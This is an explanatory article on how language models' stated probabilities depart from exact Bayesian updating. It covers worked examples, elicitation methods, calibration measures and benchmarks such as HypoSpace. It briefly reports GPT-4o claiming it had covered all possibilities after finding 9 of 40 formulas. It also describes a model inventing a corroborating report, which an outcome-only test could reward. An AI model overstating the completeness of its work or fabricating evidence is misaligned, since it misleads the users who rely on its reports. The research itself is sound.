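# How language models' stated beliefs depart from Bayesian updating, and how to test them

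## What an exact belief update requires, and what a written one can get wrong

Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical account of how a belief should change when evidence arrives. It starts with a probability for each possible explanation, then revises those probabilities according to how well each explanation predicts the evidence. Statisticians use it as a method of calculation. Philosophers, psychologists and economists also use it to judge how far people's informal reasoning departs from the ideal.

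People now paste a log file or a list of symptoms into a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask what probably happened. Scientists use these models to propose hypotheses and interpret experiments. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, call the ability to revise beliefs in light of evidence a central requirement for that scientific work. But the model's answer is usually prose, which may name a cause, add a "probably", and give a percentage if asked. That format doesn't guarantee that the answer matches what the evidence supports.

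Researchers in this field use the word "belief" in a narrow sense. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean the probability a model gives when asked, without assuming anything about an inner state behind it.

### The exact update

A server fails overnight. Based on past failures, an engineer puts the chance of a bad software release at 0.50, a network fault at 0.30, a broken disk at 0.15 and an expired security certificate at 0.05. These four causes are the hypothesis space, the full set of possibilities she assigns probability to. The numbers are her prior, what she believes before she looks at the evidence.

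Then she opens the log and finds an error message about a refused connection. For each cause she needs a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that message if that cause were the true one. A lapsed certificate nearly always produces it (0.9), a network fault sometimes does (0.2), a bad release does less often (0.1), and a broken disk hardly ever does (0.05). These likelihoods add up to 1.25, but they need not add up to 1 because each is conditional on a different cause. The 0.9 is not the probability that the certificate is to blame.

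Bayes' rule combines the two sets of numbers. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of H after the evidence. The divisor P(E) is the overall probability of the error message, which she gets by multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each of the four causes and adding the results.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
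|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad release | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.31 |
| Network | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0600 | 0.37 |
| Disk | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.05 |
| Expired certificate | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0450 | 0.28 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.1625 | 1 (before rounding) |

The certificate was unlikely before and is now a serious possibility, though it is still less likely than the network. The release was the most likely explanation a minute ago and is now the second most likely.

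The same rule has an odds form, which is often easier to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states that, for any pair of hypotheses, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the other. The odds of certificate against release started at 0.05 to 0.50, or 1 to 10. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the new odds are 9 to 10, which is the ratio of 0.28 to 0.31 in the table. This calculation doesn't need P(E). The odds form also separates disagreement about priors from disagreement about the evidence, so two engineers with very different priors can still agree that this message should multiply the odds by nine.

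When the certificate is compared with "anything else", the likelihood of the error under "anything else" is the average of its likelihoods under the other three causes, weighted by those causes' priors. That average is about 0.124, which makes the likelihood ratio 7.3. Anyone who asks a person or a model for the probability of the evidence "if the hypothesis is false" is asking for this average, even if they don't realise it.

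When more evidence comes in, the current posterior becomes the new prior and the multiplication repeats. Filbry and colleagues explain that this requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of one another once the cause is fixed.

### Three ways to spoil it

Suppose the engineer never thinks of the certificate. She divides her belief among the other three causes, does the arithmetic correctly, and arrives at 0.51 for the network, 0.43 for the release and 0.06 for the disk. These probabilities add up to one, but they leave the certificate at zero, and no evidence can raise it because zero times anything is zero. Say a colleague finds that the certificate expired at midnight, a discovery with probability 0.99 if the certificate is the cause and 0.001 if it isn't. The exact posterior for the certificate rises from 0.28 to above 0.99. The discovery is equally improbable under the engineer's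 three causes, so after rescaling, her probabilities are still 0.51, 0.43 and 0.06. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* makes the same point about surprising evidence, which sharply raises belief in a hypothesis that predicted it, "unless it is zero to begin with".

In practice she would realize she had missed the certificate and add it to the list. A model might do the same. But Bayes' rule doesn't cover this step, because someone has to choose a prior for the new hypothesis and take that probability away from the others.

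Now give her all four causes again and let her use the same error twice. Perhaps she reads it in the log and then again in a colleague's summary of the log. Multiplying by the likelihoods a second time gives:

| Cause | Exact posterior | Error counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Bad release | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Network | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Disk | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Expired certificate | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The certificate is now clearly the most probable cause, even though she has learned nothing new. The second update went wrong because it violated the independence condition. Once she has seen the message, a copy of it has probability 1 whatever the cause, so the correct second step multiplies every row by 1 and changes nothing.

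Inventing a second, similar error has the same arithmetic effect as counting one error twice. If a model writes that "the monitoring service reported the same failure" when no tool or user supplied such a report, the probability of the certificate cause again rises to 0.70. This is arguably worse than the double count, because a reader can at least trace a duplicate back to a real entry in the log. The invented report also raises the probability of a cause that may well be the true one, so a test that checks only the final diagnosis could reward the invention.

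The last fault occurs when a correct belief is put into words. The engineer correctly calculates a probability of 0.37 that the network is the cause, then writes to her manager that it is the "likely" cause. That probability is the highest of the four, but the network is still probably not the cause. The manager may be used to a scale like the one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which gives models ten phrases to choose from and sets "Likely" at 0.6 to 0.7. Without a shared scale, the meanings of such words vary even more. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which "possible" covered anything from 17 to 89 percent.

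This matters most when somebody has to update again. If a new test divides the odds on the network by three, a probability of 0.37 falls to 0.16 and a probability of 0.65 falls to 0.38. The manager and the engineer still disagree by more than a factor of two, even though they treated the same test the same way.

### Why a model's text need not follow the rule

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. No step lists hypotheses, assigns each a prior and multiplies it by a likelihood.

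*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) rejects the hypothesis, proposed by many researchers, that training on large amounts of text makes in-context learning close to Bayesian. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without retraining. The paper tests models on data whose order carries no information. On such data, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average as it generates further data points from its own predictions, and its uncertainty should shrink in a characteristic way as observations accumulate. In three experiments, the models departed from both patterns.

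More recently, Filbry and colleagues also found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they answer directly. But reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer, computed the posterior exactly when the problem specified the priors and likelihoods. A model that writes down a product such as "0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045" for each cause, then divides each product by their total, has carried out the update in the same sense as a person with a pencil. The textbook version of the server failure supplies four causes with their priors and likelihoods. In a real failure, the model has to supply the causes and the numbers itself, and it can leave out the certificate even if its arithmetic is correct.

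In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, produces the confidence it states. They used mainly trivia questions, with written reasoning switched off, and changed the model's internal activity at chosen positions in the text to see how its stated confidence changed. The important position was the line break just after the answer. When they replaced the activity there on a high-confidence question with activity from a low-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The activity at that position also explained a good deal of variation in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not. The researchers interpret this as an automatic evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, which the model stores and later retrieves. A confidence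 score can reasonably reflect such an evaluation, but this is a learned judgement about an answer, which is quite different from multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

### Getting a probability out of a model

Any test of a model's beliefs depends on elicitation, the procedure for getting a probability from the model. Most studies use one of four procedures.

The simplest way to elicit a model's stated belief is to ask for a number. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, asks after each answer for the probability that the guess is correct, and discards any reply that its software cannot read as a number between 0 and 1. Another way is to ask for a word or phrase and convert it to a number, using a scale that the prompt supplies or that the researchers build from human ratings.

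A researcher with access to the model's internals can use token probabilities instead of a written statement. If the four causes are labelled A to D, the researcher can read off the probability of each letter as the next token and rescale the four to sum to one. The same method works for a single claim with "True" and "False", where the score is P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

Repeated sampling does not need such access. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and counts the answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) uses ten samples per question, which takes little compute but gives a coarse estimate. If a model named the disk at a rate equal to the disk's exact posterior probability, about 0.05, roughly six in ten batches of ten samples would not mention the disk, and the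 researcher would record a zero for it.

Some methods are hybrids. Atwell and colleagues try asking a model how many times out of ten it would call a statement true, which takes one query instead of ten. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) have a second model read the first model's reasoning and assign the first model a belief between 0 and 1.

These methods don't always agree. Terranova and colleagues compared the four main ones on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, using 23 variants of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Token probabilities matched actual accuracy best, followed by repeated sampling, hedging words, and stated numbers. Removing the answer options partly reversed the order, and hedging words then did better than token probabilities. These models are fairly small, and the ranking may not hold for the largest ones.

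Even a single method can give different confidence scores for the same answer, depending on the text that precedes it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and remeasured each answer's token probability after different lead-in text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, switching between these two prompts reversed whether token probabilities or stated numbers looked better calibrated.

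A model's token probabilities are not necessarily its real belief, and they can differ sharply from the posterior. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) includes a record in which the prompt described evidence bearing on three possible states. A separate calculation, which combined all five pieces of evidence with the prior, gave state A a posterior of 0.94. The model's token probabilities went almost entirely to state B, for which two phrases in the prompt were literal cues.

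### Coherence, fidelity and calibration

People who call a probability "good" can mean at least three things by it.

Probabilities are coherent when they are consistent with one another. If the engineer assigns 0.37 to the network and 0.70 to "something other than the network", her probabilities are incoherent whatever the truth about the server, because they sum to 1.07 instead of 1. A bettor could sell her both bets and be certain to profit, which is called a Dutch book. Posterior fidelity is how close a stated probability is to the posterior that exact calculation gives. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often things happen. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the condition that, among all answers given with confidence t, a fraction t are correct, so a calibrated forecaster who is 70 percent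 sure is wrong 30 percent of the time.

A person's probabilities can be coherent and calibrated even if she never updates them on evidence. Suppose an engineer never opens the log, and at every failure gives the same probabilities for the possible causes, 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, which she takes from accurate records. Her probabilities are coherent. They are also perfectly calibrated, because half of all failures are bad releases and one in twenty is a certificate problem. But she ignores all the evidence about the particular failure in front of her.

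Her colleague reads the log and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but he uses priors from another company, where certificates cause 5 percent of failures. Where he works, they cause 20 percent, with the other causes reduced in proportion. Each time the error appears, he gives the certificate a probability of 0.28, but it is the cause about 65 percent of the time. His probabilities are badly calibrated even though his fidelity to the calculation he set out to do is perfect. Fidelity is always relative to a chosen prior and likelihoods, so a study that reports it has to include where those came from.

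Filbry and colleagues treat coherence as a precondition for measuring fidelity, and calibration as an "external and orthogonal criterion". *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studies coherence alone, testing whether a model's predictions stay consistent as its own generated answers accumulate, but not whether those predictions match anything outside the model.

### Three measures

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If someone gives a probability of 0.28 that the certificate was the cause, the score is (1 − 0.28)² = 0.52 if it was and 0.28² = 0.08 if it wasn't. When 0.28 is the right probability, the average score is 0.20. Someone who had double-counted and said 0.70 would average 0.38. No stated probability has a lower average score than the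 true probability, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of answers. For example, suppose 40 of 100 diagnoses are given with a confidence of 0.9 and 28 of those are right, a gap of 0.20. The other 60 are given with a confidence of 0.6 and 33 are right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11. A low ECE is only weak evidence of updating, because the engineer who ignores the log also has an ECE of zero in the long run.

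KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two whole distributions and needs no outcome. With p the exact posterior and q the stated one:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over hypotheses of p × ln(p / q)

It is zero when the two match. For the engineer who sticks to her prior after the error, the four terms add up to −0.15 + 0.08 − 0.05 + 0.47 = 0.35. For the engineer who counts the error twice, the total is 0.44.

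The score is infinite for the one who leaves out the certificate, because the formula divides by zero. Filbry and colleagues avoid this by raising every stated probability to at least one in a million, which brings her score down to about 3.2. With a floor of one in a billion, it would be about 5.1. The penalty for an omission therefore depends partly on the floor the evaluator chooses, so averages that include such cases deserve some suspicion. It also depends on the direction of the comparison. If p and q are swapped, the same omission scores only 0.32, less than the double count did in the original direction. Filbry and colleagues chose the direction that penalizes omissions more heavily because, they argue, a scientist who rejects a plausible hypothesis too early does more harm than one who is slow to abandon a refuted one.

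Scores against outcomes also depend a good deal on luck, so where an exact posterior exists, comparing a model's beliefs with it is a much more precise test than scoring them against a few hundred outcomes. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested two versions of a model on a task in which it had to infer a hidden code from three unreliable reports. Even guesses based on the exact posterior were right in only 55.5 percent of episodes. Over 512 test episodes, ECE against the true codes was 0.063 for one version and 0.048 for the other, a difference well within the noise. Measured against the exact posterior, the errors were 0.035 and 0.081, so the version that scored slightly worse on outcomes was clearly the better updater.

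### What a "calibrated update" can mean

Researchers sometimes describe an update, as opposed to a single probability, as calibrated. They may mean that it ends at the right number, which the measures above can assess. They may also mean something about the change in belief itself, which has the advantage that they can check it without knowing the right number.

A Bayesian cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Before the engineer opens the log, there is a 0.1625 chance that she will find the error and her belief in the certificate will rise to 0.28, and a 0.8375 chance that she won't find it and her belief will fall to 0.006. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.05, which is her starting belief. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. He et al. state the property as a rule for belief updates, that the expected change from any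 prior is zero. Someone who counts every log entry twice breaks the rule. Her average belief after reading the log is 0.11, so an observer who knew her habits could predict, before she opened it, that her belief in the certificate would rise on average.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that a Bayesian's expected belief movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. They measure movement as the squared change in a probability, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at one half and zero at certainty. Their example uses two fair coins and the belief that both will land heads. The belief starts at 0.25, so uncertainty starts at 3/16 and falls to zero once both coins have landed. Heads then tails takes the belief to 0.50 and then to 0, a total movement of 5/16, and two heads also give 5/16. The two sequences that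 begin with tails give 1/16 each. The average movement across the four sequences is 3/16, equal to the fall in uncertainty.

The same rule holds in the server example. Before the engineer opens the log, the expected movement in her belief about the certificate is 0.010, and so is her expected drop in uncertainty. For an engineer who double-counts the evidence, the figures are 0.071 and 0.013, so her expected movement is more than five times what her expected drop in uncertainty can justify. Augenblick and Rabin show that overreaction to evidence generally produces too much movement relative to the drop in uncertainty, while underreaction produces too little. In forecasts by more than three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found about 20 percent too much movement on average.

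Both checks apply to averages over many updates and are easy to misapply to a single case. Passing them is necessary but not sufficient for exact updating. The engineer who never opens the log passes both, because a belief that never changes shows no movement and no drift.

A belief can drift steadily in one direction and still be rational, and the most common mistake is to treat any such trend as a sign of irrationality. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) gives the example of forecasts of whether something will happen by a deadline, which often slide from 10 percent to 9 to 8 as quiet days go by. The slide is rational if a small chance of a large jump up balances each small, probable step down. The server example is similar. The engineer knows beforehand that in about 84 percent of cases her belief in the certificate will fall when she reads the log. She has no reason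 to lower it in advance, because in the remaining 16 percent it will rise more than fivefold.

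## Failing to list the possible explanations: the HypoSpace tests

The engineer in the server example left the expired certificate off her list of causes, so no later evidence could raise its probability. It is hard to measure how often language models make this mistake, because in most real problems nobody has a complete list of explanations to compare with the model's.

In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using puzzles small enough for a computer to find every explanation that fits the data. They usually collected as many proposals from each model as there were correct explanations, then used a program to count how many of those explanations the model had found.

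### What the models had to list

In one of the three kinds of puzzle, the model gets the results of disturbing single nodes in a network. It has to propose a diagram with arrows showing which nodes directly affect which others. The arrows cannot form a loop, and a disturbance affects every node downstream of the disturbed one and no others.

Suppose a company runs three services, A, B and C, and switching off A makes both B and C fail. Five diagrams fit:

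- A feeds B and C, which are unconnected.
- A feeds both, and B also feeds C.
- A feeds both, and C also feeds B.
- A feeds B, which feeds C.
- A feeds C, which feeds B.

Next, switching off B makes C fail, which rules out all but the second and fourth diagrams. Switching off C affects neither A nor B, which is consistent with both remaining diagrams. So even after all three experiments, nobody can tell whether A also feeds C directly. The HypoSpace versions have four to six nodes, and a later, larger version has 160 admissible diagrams.

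The second kind of puzzle shows a grid of block stacks from above, and the model has to say how high each stack is. With three occupied squares and one to three blocks on each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible answers. In the third kind, the model gets some records of whether two parents and their offspring have a trait, and proposes a formula built from logical operators such as AND, OR and NOT that reproduces those records.

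Chen and colleagues score the proposals in three ways. Validity is the share of proposals that fit all the observations. Uniqueness is the share that differ from every earlier proposal, whether or not they fit. Recovery is the share of admissible hypotheses that the model proposes at least once. If a model answers the first service puzzle with the chain from A to B to C twice, the first diagram twice, and one new diagram that doesn't fit, its validity is 4/5, its uniqueness 3/5 and its recovery 2/5.

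None of these measures involves a probability. A hypothesis missing from the proposals gets a probability of zero only if someone then treats the proposals as the whole hypothesis space, as the engineer did with her three causes.

### How much of the list they found

The table gives average recovery, in percent, for the hardest original network and block puzzles and for all three levels of the formula puzzle.

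| Model | Networks, 6 nodes | Blocks, 27 answers | Formulas, easy | Formulas, medium | Formulas, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 95.1 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 47.4 |
| Grok 4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 89.3 | 50.8 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 82.9 | 53.9 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 69.9 | 48.4 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 14.3 | 38.1 | 27.3 | 14.1 |
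| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 6.0 | 29.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |

GPT-4o's result on the six-node networks shows most clearly that a model can give mostly valid explanations and still miss nearly all of the possible ones. Its validity was 73 percent, so it would usually have passed a test that asked for one explanation. But only 23 percent of its proposals were new, and it found fewer than 7 percent of the diagrams.

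The original network and block puzzles were too easy to reveal many failures in the three best models, so Chen and colleagues gave them larger ones. All three still had perfect validity. On a network puzzle with 160 diagrams, recovery fell to 71 percent for GPT-5, 72 percent for Gemini and 58 percent for Grok. On a block puzzle with 125 answers, recovery was 75 percent for GPT-5, 65 percent for Gemini and 79 percent for Grok. GPT-5 therefore found 94 of the 125 block arrangements, and its other 31 proposals were repeats, although it could have listed every arrangement by going through the stack heights in order.

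The paper summarizes the coverage of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as 60 to 70 percent of the admissible sets. That fairly describes the middle of the range, but the two models scored from 47 to 100 percent depending on the puzzle.

The formula results need more caution than the others. About a third of GPT-5's proposals at the hard level didn't fit the data at all, so repetition only partly explains its low recovery there. The scoring program also merges formulas that differ in trivial ways, such as "x AND y" and "y AND x", but counts many others as different even if they give the same output for every input. One of the formula puzzles has a single observation and 40 admissible formulas. Two yes-or-no inputs give four possible cases, and the observation fixes the output for one of them, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different rules. The 40 formulas are therefore 40 ways of writing at most eight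 rules. HypoSpace counts formulas for the same rule separately because they may describe different biological mechanisms, but they give every future record of this kind the same likelihood. These data therefore can't be used to distinguish them, and a reasoner who leaves one out can still predict everything correctly.

In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by treating two hypotheses as different only to the extent that they make different predictions. Their method doesn't need a complete list of answers, so it works on open-ended problems, but without that list it can't measure what share of the explanations a model has missed. They also found that the usual practice of grading against one reference answer marks about 80 percent of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong.

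In the formula puzzles, the models tended to miss formulas with more operators. At the hard level, none of the seven models found any admissible formula with four or five operators, while GPT-5 found 68 percent of those with three or fewer. Chen and colleagues also asked three models to explain their reasoning on the puzzle with 40 formulas. Gemini found 23 and Grok found 22, and both stopped with a remark to the effect that they had enough. GPT-4o found 9 and wrote that it had covered the possibilities, which would have left a user who relied on that statement worse off than one who received only the nine formulas.

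Chen and colleagues also tested the models on a real case, the interactions of six yeast genes. GPT-5 and Grok recovered every hypothesis, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini recovered 86 percent, and the other three models produced no valid hypotheses. The scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven hypotheses to find, too few to test coverage thoroughly.

The newest models tested in HypoSpace came out in the summer of 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would do on the same puzzles. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a related task. A model interviews a simulated psychiatric patient and, at each turn, lists the disorders it is considering. *DIPSY* compares that list with the disorders still compatible with what the patient has said. On average, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 listed 59 to 65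 percent of the compatible disorders. Claude Sonnet 5 listed the smallest share of the three but made the most accurate final diagnoses, at 76 to 77 percent, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the omissions.

Still, some of those omissions may be sensible. The interview task is to give current hypotheses, and a good psychiatrist would also drop a disorder that is compatible with the evidence but very unlikely. HypoSpace is the stricter test because the task is to list every explanation that fits the evidence.

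### Why more sampling adds little

Chen and colleagues argue that asking a model more often can still fail to turn up all the possible explanations when the model is much more likely to give some than others.

Suppose a model produces a particular hypothesis with probability p on each independent draw. The chance that the hypothesis never appears in N draws is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Adding up 1 − (1 − p)^N over all admissible hypotheses, each with its own p, gives the expected number of different ones in N draws.

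Now split the hypotheses into K favourites, which together have probability α, and the rest, which share 1 − α. Each favourite can add at most 1 to the expected total, so together they add at most K. Each of the others adds at most N × p, because the chance of seeing something at least once can't exceed the expected number of times it appears. Together the others add at most N(1 − α). So:

expected number of different hypotheses ≤ K + N(1 − α)

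If a model puts 98 percent of its probability on 5 of 100 admissible hypotheses, then 100 draws will find at most 5 + 100 × 0.02 = 7 different hypotheses on average, even if every draw is valid. Tripling the number of draws raises that limit to 11. If the other 95 hypotheses are equally likely, it takes roughly 3,000 draws to find half the set and about 24,000 to find all of it. A model that gave all 100 hypotheses equal probability would find about 63 in its first 100 draws.

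If the model gives some hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, no number of draws will find it.

The argument is sound, but it can't fully explain the HypoSpace scores, because it requires independent draws. If a model were equally likely to propose any of the 27 block arrangements, 27 independent draws would include repeats by chance and find only about 17 of them on average. GPT-5 found nearly all 27. Chen and colleagues describe the draws as independent, but their formal description of each task also includes the model's earlier proposals in its input, which would explain such high scores. If the larger puzzles worked the same way, GPT-5 repeated 31 block arrangements even though its input included its previous answers.

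The bound applies much more directly to estimating a model's beliefs by asking the same question in many fresh conversations. Even if an explanation never appears in ten or a hundred samples, the model might still accept it as valid if someone suggested it.

Drawing more proposals didn't help much either. On the hard formula puzzle, Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals for three models. Recovery rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini. Extra proposals can't remove a hypothesis that a model has already found, so the falls must come from differences between runs. Making the output more random had no consistent benefit.

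### Asking for the complicated ones separately

Because the models favoured simple hypotheses, Chen and colleagues tried asking for hypotheses one level of complexity at a time, a method they call stratified decoding. For formulas, the model must first produce some with no operators, then some with exactly one, then two, and so on. The total number of requests stays the same.

On the formula puzzle, recovery rose for four of the seven models. GPT-4o went from 5 to 14 percent and Claude Opus 4 from 18 to 26, with smaller gains for Grok and Llama. None of the seven had previously found a formula with more than three operators. Now four models found at least one, and Grok found 17 percent of these formulas. But GPT-5 fell by 8 points and Gemini by 9, because they lost more simple formulas than they gained complicated ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 26 to 6 percent.

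Even these mixed results are probably better than a scientist would get on a new problem, because the researchers divided the requests among the levels in proportion to the true number of admissible formulas at each level. A scientist wouldn't know those numbers and would have to guess how many complicated explanations to ask for. For puzzles this regular, having the model write a program that lists every possibility seems a better remedy, but that only works when somebody can specify in advance what a possible explanation looks like.

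### No room for "none of these"

A reasoner who can't list every explanation can at least set aside some probability for the missing ones. If the engineer had kept 5 percent for "something else", she could have raised that probability after her colleague's discovery about the certificate.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether models leave that room. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on American medical licensing exams, and removed the correct option from half of them. The instructions told the models to pick the best answer or to abstain if no option was appropriate. On the questions with no correct option, the models picked one anyway at these rates:

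| Model | Standard prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The safety prompt encouraged models to abstain when uncertain, and it helped every model. On questions that did have a correct answer, Grok 3 became noticeably less accurate, but the other models' accuracy fell by only about one percentage point across MedQA and a second set of questions, AfriMed-QA. So the models could often detect that something was wrong with the options, but the standard prompt didn't get them to act on it. Handler and colleagues class the behaviour as premature closure, the medical term for settling on a diagnosis before having enough information.

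The forced choice shows that models act as if the list were complete, but it doesn't measure how much probability they give to "none of these." A model that picks option B may put that probability at 5 percent or 45 percent, since exam questions reward picking the least bad option.

Psychologists have measured that quantity directly in people. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked college students why cars fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. The students saw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible faults into branches, and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Other students saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Their instructions warned them that the categories probably didn't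 cover all possibilities.

Students with the full tree gave 7.8 percent to "all other problems" and 39 percent to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief combined. Without those three branches, "other" should therefore have risen to 46.8 percent, but it rose only to 14.0 percent.

Deleting the three branches and rescaling the rest to add up to 100 gives 43.2 percent for the battery and 12.8 for "other". The students with the shorter tree gave 43.2 and 14.0. On average, they did almost exactly what the engineer did when she divided her belief among three causes.

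Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience gave 21.5 percent to "other". Judging by the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree, the right figure was 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because rescaling alone would have given 9.7 percent, and the mechanics moved about a third of the way from there to the right figure. The groups had only 13 and 16 people, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

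*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a general account of such results, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of H against an alternative A is s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)). Suppose "battery" and "some other problem" each have a support of 3, so the battery gets a probability of one half. Somebody then spells out the other problems as starter, ignition and fuel, without adding any information about the car. If each of these has a support of 2, the alternative now has 6 and the battery's probability drops to one third.

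Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect in 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50 percent. The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis, and gave those three plus "none of the above" 69 percent in total. Doctors with the short list gave gastroenteritis 31 percent, and those with the long list gave it 16 percent. The researchers advise doctors to break up broad categories before judging them, which resembles what stratified decoding does for a model.

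The resemblance between people and models is easy to overstate, partly because their tasks differed. The students and doctors put numbers on categories written by someone else. The models in HypoSpace had to produce their own hypotheses and gave no numbers, while those in the medical test chose an option. The doctors with the short list also left half their probability for diagnoses that weren't on it, which is not much like a model picking a listed answer four times out of five.

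There is also no single agreed human mechanism that a model could share. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations of the fault-tree result: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that the categories are ambiguous, and that people trust the list they receive. Support theory requires probability judgments of two complementary possibilities to add up to one, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report exceptions with totals above and below one.

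Running the fault-tree experiment on a model would be a much closer comparison. The researcher would show the model the full tree in one set of fresh conversations and the shortened tree in another, then compare the percentages it gives for "all other problems". In a third set, the researcher could ask the model to list reasons why a car won't start. If it readily names the starter and the ignition but still gives "all other problems" only 14 percent with the shortened tree, it isn't failing to think of the missing causes.

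## Summaries that leave out answers the model itself considers possible: SelfReflect

Unlike the problems in HypoSpace, most questions have no complete list of correct answers, but a researcher can still compare what a model writes about its uncertainty with the answers it gives when asked the same question many times.

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can describe that spread of answers in a single piece of text. In the paper's example, a model asked many times "What is the main city of France?" mostly answers Paris, but occasionally Marseille or Toulouse. The usual ways of reporting uncertainty attach a number or a hedge to one answer, such as "Paris, 75 percent", which doesn't tell the user what the other possible answers are. The researchers wanted the model to say that the answer is Paris with 75 percent probability, but could also be Toulouse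 or Marseille.

In SelfReflect, the answers a model "deems possible" are only those it could give if someone sampled it repeatedly. This definition leaves open whether those samples amount to a belief.

### What a good summary has to preserve

Suppose a model answers Paris 75 percent of the time, Marseille 15 percent and Toulouse 10 percent. Someone betting on its next answer could set the right odds from a long list of its past answers. A summary is ideal if she could set the same odds from the summary alone.

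The summary "It's Paris" fails because a reader would bet everything on Paris. "Paris, Marseille or Toulouse" names the right cities but doesn't show that Paris is more likely. A summary that adds Orléans would lead the reader to bet on an answer the model never gives.

Statisticians call this property predictive sufficiency. With A for the sampled answers, S for the summary and B for the next answer:

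p(B | A) = p(B | S)

Kirchhof and colleagues also state this requirement using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The summary must reduce uncertainty about the next answer as much as the samples do.

Checking the equation directly is hard because the same answer can be worded in many ways. SelfReflect proves that, under mild conditions, checking one word at a time is enough. If the samples and the summary always lead to the same prediction for a hidden word in a new answer, they carry the same information about the whole answer.

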